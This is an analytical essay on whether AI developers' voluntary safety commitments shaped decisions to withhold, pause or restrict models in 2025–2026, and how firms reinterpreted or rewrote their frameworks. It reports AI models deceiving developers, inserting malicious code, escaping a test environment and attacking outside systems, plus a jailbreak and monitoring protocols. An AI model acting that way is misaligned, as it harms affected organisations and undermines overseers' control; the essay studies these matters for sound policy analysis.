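A product manager can estimate how much subscription revenue a month's delay would lose, while safety staff usually have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after poor results on alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Some users immediately said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that OpenAI was about to hold its annual developer event and that competitors might exploit the delay. He credits the company for the decision but thinks it is reckless to rely on private companies to keep making such choices, and he wants governments to assess the models.

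Commercial interests can also favor caution. Jackson points to signs that investors were reacting badly to news about model safety, and a serious accident could cost a developer far more than a late launch. But that cost is uncertain, and much of the harm would fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders, so an executive who considers only the company's losses will underestimate the risk even if she forecasts those losses accurately.

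Asked at the trial whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk, Musk said it "creates some safety risk" and agreed that this applied to his own company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. He had much less reason to admit this about xAI than to say it about OpenAI.

#### The burden of proof

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision often depends on which side has to prove its case. Suppose that delaying a release for a month would cost a developer $20m. Safety staff estimate a 0.5% to 5% chance that releasing now would cause $1bn of harm that the delay would prevent, so the expected harm is between $5m and $50m. If safety staff have to prove that the delay is worthwhile, they fail and the model is released, because the expected harm could be less than $20m. If the product team has to prove that releasing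 now is worthwhile, it fails and the model is delayed, because the expected harm could be more than $20m.

For the dangers it tracks, OpenAI's written rules put much of the burden of proof on those who want to release a model. The advisory group must be confident in the safeguards before it recommends deploying a model above the High threshold. The company also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. But the safeguards requirement applies only once a model is rated High, and if a model scores below the warning levels on the automated tests, the group may conclude that no further action is needed. Under the framework, the group should also make its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This is sensible when two safeguards work equally well, but it could discourage an adviser from asking for a long delay when she suspects a problem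 she can't yet describe precisely.

OpenAI adopted a stricter rule for its research environments after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that a monitoring system now alerts staff when a model probably violates an important security boundary. The company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, so they don't have to prove that the danger is real before stopping. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

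A launch rule could work the same way. If expert testers had an unresolved concern, the release would wait until someone explained it. Such a rule might have stopped the April 2025 update. It would also delay some harmless models, and OpenAI would have to decide whose concerns counted, since at least one employee at a large company is nearly always uneasy. The company has moved towards this approach for training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so this is still more an ambition than a rule.

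California's attorney general believes that OpenAI ignored its own rules when they got in the way of development. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that the company put growth and rapid development above safety, and kept testing dangerous models despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards since July. No court has yet tested these allegations, which concern research rather than a product launch. If they are true, a developer can set aside its safety rules even when it has no launch deadline.

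## Models held back, and what the commitments had to do with it

Anthropic and OpenAI held back several models in 2026 and paused training more than once. These decisions count as evidence for voluntary commitments only if a commitment influenced them. A developer may also hold back because a government orders it to, or because its leaders simply think a release would be unwise. Five questions help to separate these explanations:

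1. Did a written rule require the restraint?
2. Who decided on it?
3. What did it cost the developer?
4. What other motive was present, such as a recent accident, fear of lawsuits, a shortage of computing power, a share listing or publicity?
5. Can an outsider verify it?

Holding back a model is weak evidence that a commitment constrained the company if the company had nothing to lose by doing so. Independent verification also matters, because the developer is often the only source for both the original plan and the change to it.

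### Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2026 Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model far more capable than any it had previously trained. Staff reviewed the model's behavior for 24 hours before letting colleagues use it widely, a precaution the company had never taken before, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Internal use began on 24 February. Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

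On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a small number of organisations that maintain important software and allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity.

Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Its assessments under the policy covered chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their makers' intentions, and automated research, and it concluded that catastrophic risk from all of these remained low. It assessed cyberattacks, the danger that led to the decision, in a separate part of the card. The Seoul promise to hold back dangerous models probably didn't apply either, because it depends on thresholds that each company sets for itself.

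The policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a much more capable model changed its view of the risks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on an online forum, argues that the company didn't meet this requirement. Whether that is right depends partly on when Anthropic deployed the model. If it is, Anthropic failed to publish a required document on time, even though it took an expensive precaution that its policy didn't require.

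In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting until June to make a model of this class generally available. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that he listed this precaution among nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially.

Only part of the wait from February to June was extra delay, because Anthropic would have needed some time to test any new model. Six weeks passed between the start of internal use and the April announcement, and another nine before the general release on 9 June. Caution probably explains most of those nine weeks, but its role in the first six is harder to judge. Anthropic's staff could use the model throughout, so the company kept some of the benefit.

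R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) argues that a shortage of computing capacity, as well as safety, probably influenced the decision to limit the release. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped customers from using their subscriptions with outside agent software. Its chatbot had been available for 98.73% of the previous 90 days, which implies about 27 hours of interruptions. A company short of capacity might welcome a reason to launch a new model to only a few customers. But a shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic limited those customers to cybersecurity work.

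Outsiders could check some of Anthropic's claims about the model's abilities. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, believed the company because it had publicly identified numerous bugs and recruited leading technology and security firms, which would soon have noticed a false claim. That is good evidence that the danger was real, but weaker evidence about the company's motives. The restriction apparently didn't keep everyone out. Tech Trenches, a technology blog that is very critical of Anthropic, reports that an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement.

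The hold ended when Anthropic had stronger safeguards. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes riskier requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's head of product management for research said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so some legitimate scientific work would also go to the weaker model.

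Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* takes up the cynics' question of why Anthropic released Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous. Anthropic's answer depends on its filters. If they work, the public gets most of the model's abilities without the most dangerous ones. Within days, the US government decided that the filters might not work well enough.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

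On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that barred any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without the government's permission. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers to make sure it complied, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The letter contained no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way to get around a model's safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a trusted government partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found it.

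Anthropic thought the response was out of proportion. It had watched a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and it said other public models could find them without any jailbreak. Before the launch, testers including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

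The Commerce Department let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic had pledged to address the models' security risks, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

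This suspension was not voluntary restraint, because Anthropic had judged the release safe and a government with legal power disagreed. The situation was close to what Shepsle calls imperative credibility, since an outside body could stop a release whatever the company wanted. But that power came from export law, and Ghaffary and Eastland note that the order raised questions about whether export controls can lawfully regulate access to a model.

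The order also affected OpenAI. On 26 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would first offer its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to partners the administration had approved. The government had requested this, and OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two products for two weeks. OpenAI cautioned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", NDTV Profit reports. The company seems to have been responding to political pressure more than to any commitment of its own.

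### The training pauses

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI and Anthropic responded by pausing some of their training.

Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares models for deployment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September it again stopped training some of its most advanced models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards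 in place.

Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks and covered unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Researchers who normally worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, worked on safeguards instead, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual work. Such criteria make it harder for impatient leaders to end a pause early, although Anthropic wrote them itself.

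The incidents explain these pauses better than any written commitment does. Even a chemical company with no safety policy would probably stop production after an explosion. Heath links the August pause to the escape of an unreleased model from its test environment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may also have contributed, since it requires safeguards while a model at its Critical threshold is being developed, and OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra that rating on 1 September.

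The commercial effect of the pauses is also hard to estimate. A company that stops a training run keeps selling its existing models, and customers may never notice that the next one arrived a few weeks late. Anthropic's pause affected its business more because it also delayed new features. Outsiders cannot see a training run start or stop, so in both cases they mostly have to rely on the developer's account. Axios also points out that neither company was stopping altogether.

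### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

Of the models held back, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September, was the most influenced by a written rule. OpenAI had rated it Critical for cyberattacks, the first of its models to reach that level, and the company's framework requires adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests.

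The commitment therefore seems to have affected what customers received, though it didn't stop OpenAI from releasing its most capable model. OpenAI also decided for itself which safeguards were adequate. It had other reasons for caution, since its agents had attacked a real company two months earlier and it could have faced lawsuits if a customer used Astra to do the same. The restriction probably cost it some business with security firms, but much less than delaying the whole model would have.

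Outsiders can test this restriction better than most others, because any customer can ask the model for help with hacking and see whether it refuses. The UK's AI Security Institute instead tested whether Astra would attack systems without being asked. Jackson reports that in simulations Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive developers and added malicious code to open-source projects. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

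According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber filters, so the results don't show that the filters fail. The tests still show why a rule against helping hackers may be too narrow, since a model can also cause harm by going beyond the instructions of a user who never wanted an attack.

OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over this kind of behavior. It confirmed on 28 September that it would not go ahead with the planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said alignment tests showed that the model was more prone than earlier models to deceive and to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task.

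None of the thresholds in OpenAI's framework directly covers a model that deceives people or exceeds its instructions. Israel National News, relaying a CNBC report, quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" for models it ships to users. OpenAI apparently hasn't published what a model must do to meet that bar.

After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over a model's behavior, and that promise fits the decision better. This time staff had poor test results, not just an impression, and KTVU reports that OpenAI stopped the rollout over concerns its researchers had raised. The company may have learned from the earlier mistake. But it had promised only to "consider" blocking a launch, so it could have released GPT-6.1 Astra without breaking that promise.

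OpenAI lost a prominent launch, but it limited the loss. It had added two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before the announcement, and a spokesperson said more would follow soon. It will also build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra, so its investment in training isn't wasted.

Jackson expected people to dismiss the announcement as a publicity stunt and thought they would be wrong. He argued that many people in the industry believe their models are dangerous. Admitting that a flagship model deceives people also seems a risky way to advertise the company.

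Outsiders can see that OpenAI didn't release the model, but they can't repeat the company's tests without access to it. When OpenAI releases a successor from the same base, it will also be difficult for them to tell whether the company has corrected the behavior or loosened its standard for release, unless it publishes comparable results for both models.

### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November Anthropic announced a hold on the general release of new frontier models, so that its safety measures could catch up. It also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January. The company planned to spend the time moving technical staff to safety work and building computing systems that would better protect its model weights from theft, according to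 a CNN report published by Scripps News.

Anthropic added a third restriction, a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones. The wait doesn't apply to research on alignment, security or safety. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research qualifies for this exception. The exception can be hard to apply because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful.

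No existing rule required any of this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes Anthropic's actions as first steps toward following the principles he proposes for legislation, and hopes to "formalize" them over time. He says no particular incident prompted the delay, which makes it unusual among the decisions of 2026. If that is right, the delay is better evidence of a general sense of obligation than a pause that follows a break-in.

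Six weeks is a significant delay by the industry's standards. Amodei said American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it. The same report includes METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, six weeks without any progress would mean losing as much improvement as twelve weeks would have a year earlier. But Anthropic delayed only one pretraining run and could keep improving its existing models in the meantime.

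Tech Trenches doubts that anyone outside Anthropic can check the delay. Outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see when pretraining begins. Anthropic also did not delay the products it was already selling, since it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement.

The best evidence for the delay is the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus, dated 26 October, that it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so even this critic accepts that Anthropic delayed something. Anthropic seems to have made the decision at least five weeks before Amodei's essay, but drew much more attention to the delay after its shares began trading on 19 November.

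The share price is weak evidence of what the delay cost Anthropic. The shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding the company to its global indexes at the close that day, and funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. That buying could have raised the price even if the delay was expensive.

### The answers compared

The table sets the five questions against each decision. Some entries about cost and motive are judgements.

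| Decision | Did a written rule require it? | Who decided? | Cost to the developer | Other possible motives | Can an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview kept to limited access until June | No, as Anthropic confirmed | Anthropic | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account | Scarce computing capacity, publicity | Largely for the limit and the danger; not for the lead |
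| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 taken offline in June | A government order did | US Commerce Department | Nearly three weeks without either model on general sale | None; Anthropic had to comply | Yes for the order; no for its technical grounds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol limited to approved partners in June | No; the government asked for it | OpenAI, under pressure | A slower launch | Avoiding an order like Anthropic's | Partly; OpenAI disclosed the request |
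| OpenAI's training pauses in August and September | Possibly in August | OpenAI | Two weeks of some training in August; unclear for September | Incidents, liability | Hardly |
| Anthropic's training pause in the summer | Apparently not | Anthropic | Several weeks of some training, plus delayed features | Incidents, liability | Hardly |
| GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions restricted in September | Yes, though OpenAI judged what was adequate | OpenAI | Probably some business with security firms | Incidents, liability | Partly; customers can test refusals |
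| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved in September | No; OpenAI had promised only to consider such cases | OpenAI | A major launch, but not the base model | Incidents, liability, publicity | Yes for the missing release; no for the test results |
| Anthropic's release hold and pretraining delay in November | No | Anthropic | At least six weeks on one training run, plus later sales | Share listing, publicity | Not for the dates, though the prospectus supports the delay |

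### Norms or discretion

These cases can support the view that norms are starting to work. A convention of holding back dangerous models needs precedents, and before 2026 it had few. The best known was GPT-2, which OpenAI at first withheld from the public in 2019. By the end of 2026, two direct rivals had each withheld a new model from general release, citing safety and apparently accepting a cost. The next developer with a similar model will find it harder to release it without an explanation.

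Amodei suggests that such a norm could spread through hiring. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Restraint would therefore help a company hire, and its rivals would want to match that advantage. The evidence is Amodei's own account, and Mowshowitz worries that some candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which could lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care.

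Commitments to test models may also have done more to hold models back than the rules about release. Anthropic withheld Mythos after its staff studied the model's hacking ability, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests. Both companies had promised the White House in 2023 that they would test their models, and leaders need to look for a danger before they can act on it. Still, both companies would probably run many of these tests anyway, because they need to understand the products they sell.

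The case that developers acted at their own discretion is stronger when it comes to their written promises. Of the decisions in the table, only the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra clearly followed from a commitment the developer had already made. In February 2026, the month its staff began using Mythos, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development. Semafor reports that a board member contrasted the new, more flexible policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic's most costly restraint therefore came after it had given itself more freedom to go ahead. Its leaders used that freedom cautiously, but they or their successors could be less cautious next time.

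Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's record mixed. He writes that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances dictate its decisions in ways outsiders don't notice. The same could be said of OpenAI, which shelved one model in September while planning to release others soon.

Both views could be partly right. People may follow a new norm by choice for years before they feel bound by it, and outsiders can't easily tell the two stages apart. A harder case would be a finished model that fails a safety test just as a rival prepares to launch, in a year without serious incidents. If the company's leaders wanted to release the model but said they couldn't, that would be much stronger evidence of a norm than any decision in the table.

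Jackson is less concerned with the motive than with the fact that a company made the decision, which he finds "incredibly worrying". OpenAI had repeatedly failed to secure its models internally and had been slow to tell the authorities about one of the resulting incidents. Even if OpenAI keeps making sensible choices, developers trying to catch up have strong incentives to ignore safety concerns.

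Both companies accept part of this argument. OpenAI said in June that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Amodei warns in his November essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

The order against Fable 5 suggests that letting a government decide, as Jackson wants, wouldn't by itself make the decision easier to check. The Commerce Department acted through a private letter that didn't explain the danger in any detail. NDTV Profit reports that when the department lifted the controls, neither it nor Anthropic described the technical changes that had satisfied officials. Customers who got the model back on 1 July therefore couldn't judge its safety any better than when they lost access.

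## Escaping a commitment by reinterpreting or rewriting it

A developer can release a model without openly breaking a promise by reading the promise narrowly or amending it. Critics accused xAI, OpenAI and Google of escaping their own rules through narrow readings between August 2025 and February 2026, although xAI's case comes close to an open breach. Anthropic rewrote its rules instead, most importantly in May 2025 and February 2026.

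### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first launch the company treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. For a model with High cyber capability, the framework's table of thresholds requires safeguards against misuse before customers get the model. It also requires safeguards against *misalignment*, meaning a model that acts against its makers' intentions, for "large-scale internal deployment".

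The reason, according to the risk column, is that a model with these skills might get around the systems OpenAI uses to contain and monitor it. But the column attaches a condition to this risk, "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy means the ability to carry out something like a whole cyberattack without human direction. The safeguards column doesn't repeat the condition.

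The Midas Project argued that the High rating was enough to require the misalignment safeguards, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had already responded in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, where it called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

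OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework. Staff are supposed to choose safeguards by working out how a risk could arise, and if the risk depends on autonomy that the model lacks, there is nothing to guard against. But OpenAI also lists a lack of autonomy among the claims staff can make to show that a misaligned model would be safe. That suggests staff should make the argument in a Safeguards Report, where the advisory group can assess it, rather than use it as a reason not to write one.

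The critics' reading predates the dispute. An April 2025 forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said that High cyber capability "probably" triggers the misalignment safeguards. The hedge is a small point in OpenAI's favor because it suggests the wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, saw no ambiguity, and The Midas Project reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, didn't either. The critics' reading seems better, though it isn't the only possible one.

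Even if OpenAI's reading of the clause were right, its evidence would be a problem. The company treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it *could not rule out* that the model had crossed the threshold. For autonomy, it instead relied on having no evidence that the ability was present, while admitting that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. If OpenAI had applied its cybersecurity standard to autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

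The system card contains evidence on both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, compared with about 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still making progress on hard problems after tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in an outside firm's test of multi-stage attacks.

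The disputed clause covers use by OpenAI's own staff, not sales to customers. Even on the critics' reading, OpenAI could have released the model on 5 February if it had limited internal use until the safeguards were ready. That limit would have been awkward because OpenAI's engineers rely on its coding models. OpenAI was already monitoring internal use, but it reviewed the model's actions only after they happened, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal risks.

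The same clause came up again after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reports that some experts doubted the company had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards. The attack shows that a model escaping its maker's controls was a realistic risk, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was unsafe in February.

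### Grok Code Fast 1 and the 50% limit

xAI's rule was much harder to misread. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August of that year, made it a condition of deployment that a model have a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a public test that asks a model a question neutrally, then puts it under pressure to lie, and compares the answers. The score counts how often the model contradicts its own apparent beliefs. A higher score is therefore worse, and a model with 50% or more fails.

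Six days later, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) for a model intended for programming tools. The model's dishonesty rate was 71.9%, higher than that of xAI's main model, Grok 4. xAI wrote that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns".

The framework contains no exception for coding models. The model card also states that people can use the model for general chat, which is why xAI ran the test. The Midas Project argues that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on a computer than in one that only chats. This is plausible, since a programmer who asks a coding agent whether the software passed its tests may rely on the answer without checking it.

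xAI could have tried another defence. Its framework allowed that the expected benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. The example it gave was a model with dangerous cyber abilities that goes only to trusted defenders. The Grok card doesn't invoke this provision, estimate any benefits or even mention the 50% limit. Nor does it name anyone who decided that the result was acceptable. xAI offered a reason for not worrying about the score, but it never offered a reading of its rule that would have permitted the release.

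Even a numerical limit can leave room for interpretation. xAI's framework set a limit of 50% on the dishonesty rate but didn't specify whether the model should reason before answering. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page for its cloud customers, reports that Grok 4 Fast later had a dishonesty rate of 47% when it reasoned first and 63% when it didn't. The Midas Project reports that Grok 4.1 Thinking then had an "honesty rate" of 49%, by which it presumably means a dishonesty rate. The two scores just under 50% don't by themselves show whether the limit had begun to influence xAI's training or the company had learned to do well on one test.

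xAI kept the limit in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), its December revision, and had removed it by the version that took effect on 30 June 2026. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) also drops a second limit, under which a model could answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The new text sounds strict, because xAI will release a model only if it finds the risks "acceptable". But that finding rests on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

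People outside xAI could easily see that 71.9 was more than 50, but they can't so easily show that an overall judgement was wrong. The company still appears to run a version of the old test, since the contents page of xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists one called "MASK-Rectified", but the June framework sets no required score for it.

The loss to safety may be small. A 2025 post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, argued that MASK is almost irrelevant to the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model. If that is right, xAI had set a clear numerical limit on the wrong thing, but it could have answered the criticism by setting a limit on a better test.

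### Gemini 3 Deep Think

The third dispute was about what counts as a new model. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as quoted by The Midas Project, commits the company to evaluate updates that bring "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

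The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the launch was safe. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this model, which would mean that customers had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

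Google's first answer is weak even if Deep Think did run on the older model. The quoted clause depends on how much an update improves performance, not on whether the company trained a new model. A rise in score from 31.1% to 84.6% is hard to call immaterial. Scores on abstract puzzles reveal little about whether a model can help with a biological weapon, but the evaluation is meant to find that out.

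The second answer is stronger. As quoted, the clause requires Google to evaluate the update but not to publish the results before launch. If Google ran suitable tests in time, it may have kept this promise even though outsiders couldn't tell. This case is less certain than the other two because it rests on one campaign group's account of its correspondence and an inference from the date of a later release. Google could resolve most of the uncertainty by stating which model customers were using on 12 February and when it tested that model.

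### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards, modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The company made an unusually strong promise to stop training more powerful models if its ability to train them got ahead of its safeguards, and to wait until the safeguards caught up. The table traces that promise through the policy's main revisions.

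| Version | If the required safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic will "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" |
| 2.0, October 2024 | It may use interim measures that give the same assurance; failing that, it will restrict the model and stop training comparable ones |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The same, but the security standard for Level 3 no longer covers some insiders |
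| 3.0, February 2026 | It no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor |

Under the 2023 version, falling behind led directly to a pause, but the 2024 revision made a pause the last resort. The change was defensible, because a company has little reason to stop work while it builds a permanent measure if a quick temporary one protects people equally well. But the revision also gave the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer a new decision to make about whether a temporary measure was good enough.

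#### The security standard before Claude Opus 4

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 safeguards. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes that threshold as the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons, such as biological weapons.

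Level 3 required Anthropic to protect the model's weights from theft, including by employees. After the May revision, this requirement no longer covered theft by "sophisticated" insiders, meaning employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. It also no longer covered insiders working under pressure from a foreign state. Anthropic regarded the change as minor. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, was less sure, because the company had not disclosed how many employees had that kind of access.

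An employee who can reach those systems is presumably better placed to steal the weights than one who can't, so the exclusion meant the standard no longer covered some of the most capable potential thieves. Such people are also very hard to defend against, and Anthropic may have concluded that its original standard was unrealistic for a company of its size. If so, it should have found that out before a model depended on the standard. Eight days before the launch, Opus 4 was almost certainly finished, and if Anthropic's leaders had kept the old wording, they might have had to delay the launch or admit that they had missed their own standard.

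Anthropic changed what the safeguards had to achieve once a model reached the capability threshold. It left the threshold itself alone, and changing that would have attracted more attention. Both kinds of change can have the same effect on a release, but a reader who looks only at the thresholds will miss a change to the safeguards.

#### Version 3.0

The rewrite of 24 February 2026 went much further, dropping Anthropic's promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to The Midas Project, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

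Version 3.0 replaces the old rule with two kinds of published document. In Frontier Safety Roadmaps, Anthropic describes the safety work it plans, and in Risk Reports it assesses the dangers of its models. Outsiders could learn more from these documents than they knew before. But Anthropic could disclose in a Risk Report that a model was dangerous and go ahead anyway, whereas the first version would have required it to stop.

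Anthropic doesn't seem to have restored the promise since. None of its rules required the training delay it announced in November, and a reader still can't tell from the policy what would make the company pause again.

### Karnofsky's defence and the critics' reply

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, has defended the change. The Midas Project quotes him as writing that the earlier policy put Anthropic under "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities. If the company had found that a model crossed certain thresholds, it might have had to slow down, with ruinous consequences, while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky doesn't believe that the company made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

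A fourth illustration, with invented figures, shows how this could work. Suppose staff think there is a 30% chance that a new model is above a threshold. If the leaders declare it safe and are wrong, the company will eventually lose $1bn, so the expected cost of declaring it safe is $300m. If declaring it dangerous requires a pause that costs $2bn, leaders who consider only the company's money will declare it safe. If it instead requires extra safeguards and a frank public report, which together cost $100m, they will declare it dangerous. The milder rule produces a more truthful rating, and customers get a model with better safeguards.

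OpenAI was willing to assume that GPT-5.3-Codex had High cyber capability, for which it had prepared misuse safeguards over several months. But it would not assume long-range autonomy, which would have required safeguards that it admitted were still immature. This difference is what we would expect if Karnofsky's argument is right, though it doesn't prove that the burden of the safeguards decided either judgement.

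The argument also supports defending the revision as more honest. If Anthropic's leaders had concluded by early 2026 that they would never pause alone while rivals continued, leaving the promise in place would have misled employees, customers and legislators who relied on it. These groups can better predict the company's behaviour from a weaker promise that it means to keep.

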